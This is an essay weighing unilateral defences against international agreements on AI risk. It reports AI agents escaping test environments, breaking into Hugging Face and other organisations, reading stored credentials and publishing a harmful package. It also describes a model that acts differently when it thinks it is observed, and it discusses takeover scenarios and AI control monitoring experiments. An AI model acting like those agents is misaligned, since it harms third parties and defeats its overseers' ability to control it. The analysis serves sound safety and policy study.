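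| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| When the break-ins began | 11 July, at Hugging Face | April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, within days | Anthropic, about three months later |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | 24 July |
| When it told the victims | 20 July | 27 July |
| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both developers went public within a week of finding out, so most of the delay came before they knew. A rival state might take much longer, especially if it would have to admit what its military was testing. Governments can try to learn about such projects themselves. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, want the United States to assess what hostile states could do with AI and what might happen if somebody lost control of a highly capable model. Good intelligence would give a defender time to prepare,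 but somebody with access to the machines would still have to stop them.

In these cases the systems were trying to pass a test, and their developers could switch them off. That may not be true of more capable systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

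One developer's caution does little about a danger that any developer can cause. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a system that threatens everybody. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, that chance falls to 7.8%. Defences that prevented serious harm from half of the remaining failures would lower the chance of serious harm to 3.9%. In this example, good defences reduce the risk more than one developer's perfect conduct does, but they still leave a risk that few people would accept.

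### Why a shield doesn't slow a race

Competing developers have a reason to spend less time on safety, even if everyone involved would prefer to go slowly. Suppose A and B are racing to build a system worth 100 to whoever finishes first. If both are careful or both hurry, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. The winner's system causes a disaster 2% of the time if the winner was careful and 10% if it hurried, and each developer loses 200 in a disaster. A shield halves that loss.

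| A's choice | A's payoff if B is careful | A's payoff if B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no shield | 46 | 3 |
| Hurry, no shield | 63 | 30 |
| Careful, with a shield | 48 | 12 |
| Hurry, with a shield | 72 | 40 |

Without a shield, A does better by hurrying, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 30 each, when they could have had 46 each if both had been careful. With the shield, both still hurry but get 40 each. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the chance of a disaster stays at 10%. The shield also makes hurrying slightly more attractive. With it, A gains 24 rather than 17 by hurrying against a careful rival, because A has less to lose.

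The result depends on how bad the disaster is. Without a shield, A would stay careful as long as B did if the harm to each side exceeded about 470. But if B hurried, the harm would have to exceed about 1,900 before A preferred to be careful, because B would probably win and cause most of the risk anyway. Fear of disaster therefore restrains a developer much better when it trusts its rival to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a related model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), that the danger grows with the number of competing teams and can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress.

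Recent evidence shows the pace of competition more clearly than its effect on safety. METR studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that during those weeks Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

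None of this proves that Anthropic cut safety work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, so the company may have been moving faster than its safety process recognised.

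Competition also limits what a developer can tell outsiders. Anthropic removed many details from METR's report on the company's progress. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Removing them is sensible in a race, but it makes METR's findings harder for outsiders to check.

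A developer can still slow down by itself, as OpenAI did when it delayed some large training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. It can also set aside money and staff for safety that managers can't reassign when a deadline approaches. But if competitors continue, it loses ground with each month of delay, so such restraint is hard to sustain unless the same rules bind them too.

### When the failure starts inside the defender

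Most defences are designed for threats from outside, but OpenAI's agents began inside its research systems and attacked those systems as well as Hugging Face. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over internal software, so they disconnected it and made repairs. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July problem hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating.

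Anthropic's staff took longer to notice their incidents, and might have taken longer still if OpenAI hadn't published its own. The models responded differently when they found signs that a target was real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised this in all four runs and continued the attack each time, while an unreleased newer model stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated cases rather than a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

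A developer can do much of the necessary work here without anyone else's agreement. It can isolate risky tests, watch them as they run, and let the person on duty stop them without asking a manager. OpenAI now expects its safety and security teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

A company cannot assess itself independently. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's so the team could publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

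Evaluators still depend on developers to invite them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes any important removals. It also acknowledges that, when making decisions about the text, it took into account that the exercise might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after serious incidents. A legal right to inspect would reduce that problem because the company couldn't refuse the next visit in response to an unwelcome report.

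### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Some experts blame these incidents more on poor security than on uncontrollable AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes that such test systems are designed to break into servers, and that the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness". Keirstead, a security specialist, told The Stack that a properly monitored environment would have raised an alarm as soon as an agent got out. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely.

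The official reports support much of this, Anthropic's most strongly. Anthropic's test machines had internet access by mistake, which the company and its testing partner could have discovered by checking the connections beforehand. The organisations that were broken into also had ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. Better practice on either side might have prevented the harm, and the victims could have improved their own without anyone's help.

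The technical report shows that monitoring tools at OpenAI raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, although Keirstead had suspected that nobody was monitoring the environment beyond recording the models' output. Staff responded to both alerts but underestimated what they had found. After staff repaired one flaw, the agents found another that nobody had known about, and the agents also used unknown flaws at Hugging Face. Quick patching can't fix a flaw before anyone has discovered it. Complete isolation might well have worked, although some research tasks need outside software or data.

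OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the activity, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but METR didn't check them. OpenAI also used what it learned from this investigation to improve its monitoring, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

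Part of the problem arose before the tests, in one training run that helped produce the main model. Agents increasingly probed their surroundings in ways they weren't supposed to, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. A stronger barrier would have contained that tendency but not removed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" in the limited sense that the agents' behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, even if they had no malicious aims.

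Ordinary security would therefore probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents and greatly limited OpenAI's. This is only partly reassuring to anyone outside those companies, because two wealthy developers with specialist security teams didn't take precautions they now describe as necessary, and a country can't make a rival's laboratory take them.

### Harm that arrives through other people

A well-protected country still receives travellers from less protected ones. Air filters and masks might reduce the number of people each case infects at home to 0.8, which is enough to end a domestic outbreak. But each infected traveller would still start a short chain of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five infections on average, including the traveller's own. With 100 infected arrivals a day, the country would have about 500 infections a day for as long as the disease continued abroad. Reducing the number of people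 each case infects to 0.5 would cut the daily total to about 200. To get below 100, the country would have to keep infected travellers out.

Financial links can spread harm even between rivals. In November 2023, ransomware hit the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted the settlement of trades in US government bonds. This affected the firms on the other side of those trades, although the attackers hadn't touched their computers. AI could make such attacks more frequent, and a bank that secures its own network still depends on its trading partners being able to pay.

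Software supply chains can spread damage faster still. One of Anthropic's models published a harmful package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company that had installed the package to scan it for malware, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. The registry's defences then removed the package, which protected everybody who hadn't yet downloaded it.

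A party can reduce its exposure by holding reserves, lining up alternative suppliers and testing new software on machines that contain no secrets. These measures give it time, but it can't replace every supplier or trading partner for long. It may be cheaper to help others protect themselves. A rich country can pay for a poorer one's disease monitoring, or a software company can fund the maintainers of a component it uses. Such help needs the recipient's consent but usually not a rival's, so it is often possible even when relations between major powers are bad.

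### When nobody knows an adequate defence

All the previous dangers would shrink if more people adopted good defences, but even universal adoption might not be enough against mirror life. Mirror life consists of hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, that mirror bacteria might escape many of the natural defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made such bacteria, and the scientists thought doing so would probably take at least another decade. AI might shorten that time if it speeds up biological research generally.

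They concluded that existing countermeasures would fall far short. A country could still protect some people with filtered air, respirators and whatever medicines worked. But it couldn't protect its farms and forests this way, and people would still need food. Defences that might get a country through a one- or two-year pandemic would be much less useful if the danger stayed in the environment.

The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. Researchers who work with mirror-image molecules have replied that mirror life is still a long way off and that broad restrictions could hold back useful medicines. The two positions are largely compatible, because many of these molecules can be made without building an organism, but people will disagree about which research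 comes too close to building one.

One state can refuse to fund mirror life and regulate its own laboratories, but this delays the danger rather than preventing it, because a single project elsewhere would be enough. Agreement between states may be unusually achievable, however. Mirror life currently meets two of Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban fairly well, since few people want it and making it would take large, visible facilities. A state also has little to gain by breaking a ban in secret, because the organisms would threaten its own population. The harder cases are a group that wants to cause a catastrophe and a laboratory that believes it has made the work safe.

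### When strong defences create the danger

Nuclear deterrence could weaken even without a missile shield, because AI might help a rival find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 50% chance of locating each one at a given moment. The rival finds all four about 6% of the time. If better tracking raises the chance for each to 90%, the rival finds all four about 66% of the time.

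Even then, at least one submarine would stay hidden a third of the time, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. A rational rival would probably not attack at those odds, but the country with the submarines might not trust its rival to be rational. It could prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack, or let commanders fire without waiting for orders. Either step would make a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be an error. A government that believed it had only minutes to save its deterrent would have less time to recognise such an error.

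A state can make its own forces and communications harder to attack, protect its warning systems from hacking, and keep people in charge of decisions to launch. These steps make the state less likely to fire by mistake, which also benefits its rival, but they don't protect the rival's submarines. If one side's tracking or missile defence continues to improve, the other side will feel safer only if it can see some limit on them or build forces they can't threaten. Threats to sabotage AI projects would give frightened governments another reason to strike early.

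Strong defences can also remove restraints on whoever holds them. A state that no rival could hack, deter or retaliate against could make demands it now considers too risky. Inside a country, a leader who wants to ignore the courts needs soldiers and officials who will obey. If AI systems guarded the networks, analysed the intelligence and ran much of the security forces, the leader would need fewer of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns about AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into systems, and small groups with exclusive access to the best capabilities.

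Private companies can acquire some of this power without intending to. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack material. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Tech Policy Press discussed the political awkwardness of using a Chinese open model to deal with an attack by an American developer's agents. The providers had good reason to block such material, but in effect they also decided which tools a victim could use during an emergency. Open-weight models make victims less dependent on providers, but attackers can use them just as freely.

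Some defences raise this problem much less than others. A respirator or a public software fix protects people without giving its maker much control over them. An AI system that can monitor every network in a country gives its operator a great deal of control, so courts, legislators or outside inspectors need to be able to find out how the operator uses it. Zelikow and colleagues want the United States to build its AI defences together with allies, mainly because talent, chips and computing power are spread across many countries. Sharing control would also make it harder for one government to use the defences for its own purposes, though countries outside the coalition would have no control over them.

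## Can unilateral defence replace an agreement between rivals, or only buy time for one?

A country that can't make a rival's laboratory safe can prepare for that laboratory's failures or try to agree with the rival on how to prevent them. Most people in this debate want some of both, but they disagree about which will matter more as AI gets more capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly favour preparation and think restricting the technology usually does harm. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, think that preparation would be useless against an AI far more capable than people, and that governments must therefore agree not to build one.

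### The argument over "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about how the next few years might go. In the worse of its two endings, companies and governments trust AI systems that secretly have aims of their own. American and Chinese systems together create a successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it silently infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

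Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

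Buterin's case on biology relies on several modest defences whose effects multiply. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected threefold, and strengthening people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make an 18-fold cut. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a cut that large would stop even measles, or come very close. But Buterin's overall range is 10 to 20, and a tenfold cut would leave measles spreading. The factors are guesses, and the threefold one depends on infected people staying at home.

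Buterin expects software defenders to win in the end, because a developer with an excellent flaw-finder can run it before releasing anything. This is the extreme case in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where the defender finds every flaw. He admits that most security experts are less optimistic, but argues that if millions of superintelligent copies can't produce secure code, then superintelligence is less powerful than it would have to be for the story to work. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. It might be enough to equip politicians, officials and programmers, since everything important in the story happens within about one election cycle.

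Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a strong position to lose, though he doesn't claim that humans would win such a war comfortably. This would only work if Consensus-1 didn't control all the world's police and armed forces, couldn't hack every country's defences at once, and people still wanted to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that those conditions would hold. He expects that by 2028 the leading companies would have absorbed or crushed their competitors, so the trusted but treacherous AI would be doing most of the research. It could run plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect the few that might stop it. A country such as France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still face an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. Kokotajlo concedes that real events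 would probably be messier than his story, more like a war than a sudden massacre. He still expects humans to lose, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo thinks a defender whose AI is six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months. The researcher Tom Davidson replied under Kokotajlo's post that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month gap shouldn't matter much. That is a good argument about air filters and robot factories, but a weaker one about software, where six months can be the whole head start.

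Davidson and Lukas Finnveden then argued about whom a treacherous AI would side with. Finnveden expects several such systems to cooperate against humans and divide what they gain, while Davidson thinks one of them might betray the others to humans in return for a share. Nobody has evidence on this yet.

Neither Buterin nor Kokotajlo wants defences in place of an agreement. Buterin would still like superintelligence to come later, and thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the least intrusive way to delay it. Kokotajlo wants international coordination to govern the development of superintelligence. Both reject the idea that the only safe path is for one well-meaning company to win the race.

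### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying that unilateral defence can replace an agreement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work to use those products. Changing organisations is slow. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads at that speed, people will have time to notice harms and respond to them.

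Like Helen Toner, they oppose trying to stop powerful models from spreading. They expect this to become unenforceable as training gets cheaper, and they worry that a few dominant models would become single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which puts protection where the harm would happen. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the link in the message.

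A party can do much of this alone, but defences are also adopted slowly. Moody's puts the median time organisations take to fix flaws that attackers are already using at about three months, while a criminal can try a new model without anyone's approval. The argument from slow adoption therefore works much better for accidents in hospitals and banks than for deliberate attacks on them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a related complaint in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. One missing product doesn't prove much, but successive American administrations have published biodefence plans since 1996 and never fully funded them, which is better evidence for his complaint.

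In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree, mostly about how long the normal period will last and whether it will end abruptly.

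### The case that only limits will do

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, so they can't reliably choose the systems' aims.
2. A superintelligence with other aims would want resources that people need to live.
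3. It would win the resulting conflict, by means that people can't predict.

A beginner who plays the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. For the same reason, even a long list of defences against known attacks doesn't reassure MIRI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints comments in which Soares applies this reasoning to security, writing of the "utter futility" of human security measures once AI systems really begin improving themselves.

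If this is right, it doesn't matter which country builds the system, and being ahead is no protection. Only an agreement that covers every capable developer would help. Supporters accept that under such an agreement the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse.

The chess comparison assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster can usually beat a far stronger program in a slow game if the program starts without its queen, and Buterin's defences are meant to put the AI at a similar disadvantage. Whether that would be enough depends on how much stronger the AI is, and on whether people have already removed that disadvantage by letting it run their armies and laboratories.

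### Companies that build defences and still want a brake

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories appealed to a government because competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

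OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and both run programmes that give defenders early access to their models. Evidently many of the people who make these defences don't consider them sufficient. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Not all of them expect pacing to work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because planning is better than panicking in a crisis.

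Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He writes that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei thinks defences can work but are arriving too slowly, and that an extra year or two would make a big difference.

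In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also counts AI among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

Companies rarely slow down for long without such rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, credits OpenAI for pausing its largest training run for a few weeks, but notes that the company's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

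A country might have more room to slow down than a company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead. It puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept up their full speed, the Chinese developers would gain six months and nearly catch up. But they would probably gain less than that, because they would have fewer new American advances to copy. Nobody has tried this, and the estimate of how much China copies is uncertain. If that estimate is right, one side can gain some time by slowing down as well as by defence.

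### What evidence would change their minds?

People who trust in resilience expect small failures to serve as warnings and lead to repairs before a large one happens. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that pattern, since nobody died and OpenAI tightened its controls. Kokotajlo and MIRI instead expect a dangerous system to behave well until it can win. They should worry less if tests could reliably show how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but the tests are getting less reliable. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

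How fast defences spread is easier to measure. Buterin's argument would be much stronger if owners started installing fixes within days and most large buildings had filtered air. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be harder to defend if hospitals, armies and power companies gave AI control of critical systems within a year or two rather than over decades.

The hardest thing to test is whether a weaker system can hold off a stronger one. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tried a small version in *AI Control* (2023). They told GPT-4 to slip hidden flaws into code, and an older, weaker model with a little human help caught most of them. Researchers could repeat this with wider gaps between the two models. AISI could also rerun its simulated company network with the newest model attacking and last year's best model defending. If the defender's success fell quickly as the gap grew,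 there would be less reason to trust Buterin's "slightly less" superintelligent helpers.

Good results would probably not persuade MIRI, which would answer that a real superintelligence wouldn't show its best methods in a test. That answer is consistent with MIRI's argument, but it means hardly any experiment on today's systems could be strong evidence against that argument.

### Do defences make a bargain easier?

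Suppose a deal to limit AI is worth 3 to each side if both keep it, having no deal is worth 0, and keeping the deal while the other side cheats is worth −9. As with the shared verification tool, the trust that each side needs is *L*/(*G* + *L*), where the gain *G* and the loss *L* are measured against having no deal. That gives 9/12, or 75%. Defences make having no deal more bearable, so each side is less eager to sign, but they also reduce the harm from being cheated, which makes signing safer.

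| What A's defences improve | No deal | A keeps the deal, B cheats | Trust that A needs in order to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −9 | 75% |
| Only life without a deal | 1 | −9 | 83% |
| Only the harm from being cheated | 0 | −3 | 50% |
| Both | 1 | −3 | 67% |

(These numbers are invented too.)

Patched hospitals and stocks of respirators help with or without a deal, as in the bottom row. With these payoffs, such defences make a bargain easier only if they help more than four times as much when B cheats as when there is no deal. If they added 1 without a deal and 2 when B cheats, for example, A would need 80% trust rather than 75%. They may well help more when B cheats, since a secret project could do more damage than an open one that others are preparing for, but nobody knows whether the difference is that large.

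Unilateral action has helped bring about some agreements and obstructed others. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without waiting for other countries. American manufacturers had to find substitutes, so they had less to lose from the international limits that governments agreed in Montreal in 1987. In 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to sweeping nuclear cuts at Reykjavik. They failed largely because Reagan wouldn't confine work on his planned missile shield to the laboratory, and they signed a narrower treaty the next year, after Gorbachev dropped his demand for that limit. Few defences against AI misuse are like the shield, which Reagan didn't want to bargain away and the Soviet Union feared.

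### Osgood's small steps

Acting alone can also start a negotiation. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), under the name "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything, and invites some response. The rival must be able to see that the step happened. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. Throughout, the first side keeps enough strength to retaliate, so no single step puts it at serious risk.

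Governments have since done several things that resemble GRIT, although they didn't always have Osgood in mind.

| Year | Unilateral step | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | John F. Kennedy promises not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere if others also refrain | The Soviet Union signs a partial test ban within two months |
| 1969 | Richard Nixon gives up biological weapons | The Soviet Union signs a ban in 1972 and secretly expands its own programme |
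| 1985 | Gorbachev stops nuclear tests | The United States goes on testing, and Soviet tests resume in 1987 |
| 1991 | George H. W. Bush withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad | Gorbachev announces similar cuts eight days later |

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated 1963 as a successful trial of the idea, although the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months earlier and their diplomats had been discussing a test ban for years. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both leaders worried about who would end up with its weapons. Laboratory experiments exclude some of these other reasons to cooperate. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed them in 1978 and found that steps like Osgood's increased cooperation, though the participants were playing games for very small stakes. This evidence suggests that a unilateral step can start an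 exchange when the rival already has some reason to want one.

The Soviet cheating on biological weapons shows how much Osgood's condition about visibility matters. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. It adds that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

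Amodei's first step in September was close to what Osgood had in mind. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and called for other companies to do the same. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The White House accord later that month recommended similar measures to the whole industry. This is the best recent evidence that a unilateral step can become a shared standard. But the step was an easy one, and OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after the Hugging Face attack.

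Amodei says that good practices often spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice, though he is describing his own company's influence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its competitors to hurry too.

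There is much less sign of an exchange between the United States and China. Amodei combines his offer of coordination with tighter export controls on chips, so Beijing has little reason to see it as conciliatory. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress until it agrees to a mutual deal, which is nearly the reverse of Osgood's solution.

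### Can defence use up the time for a bargain?

Rivals can lose the chance to agree while each pursues its own defence, for instance when one side's defence encourages the other to build a weapon that makes the next agreement harder to check. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several independently aimed warheads, partly to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence. The 1972 arms agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. The Soviet Union deployed similar missiles a few years later, and both arsenals grew enormously. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

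With AI, the worry is more that successful defences would make leaders complacent. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government, tell Shapira that they expect an emergency deal between Trump and Xi, rather than a treaty, after an AI incident has killed many people. If they are right, defences that keep incidents small could also postpone the deal. There is hardly any evidence either way, and the possibility doesn't justify leaving anybody unprotected. Smaller incidents have already led to some talks. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

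China's attitude is probably a bigger obstacle to an agreement than American complacency. Chan reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and officials think self-improving AI is still a long way off, so they see little urgency in slowing down. They do take cyberattacks seriously, especially since Anthropic announced Mythos. An agreement about hacking tools may therefore be possible years before one about superintelligence.

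China and the United States couldn't verify a slowdown today even if both were willing. The Harris brothers say the technology doesn't exist yet, and CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require developers in several countries to confirm that the others had stopped. Developing the technology takes time, so if a government waits for a crisis before starting, the crisis may be over or out of control before inspectors have anything to use.

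That work doesn't need a rival's permission. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to fund verification technology alongside resilience and diplomacy, although they aren't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides. Buterin points out that many of the technologies that protect hardware from hackers could also help inspectors check that a rival is keeping to a treaty. A government can develop those technologies for its own data centres now, but its rival would have to install them too before inspectors could use them to verify the rival's compliance.
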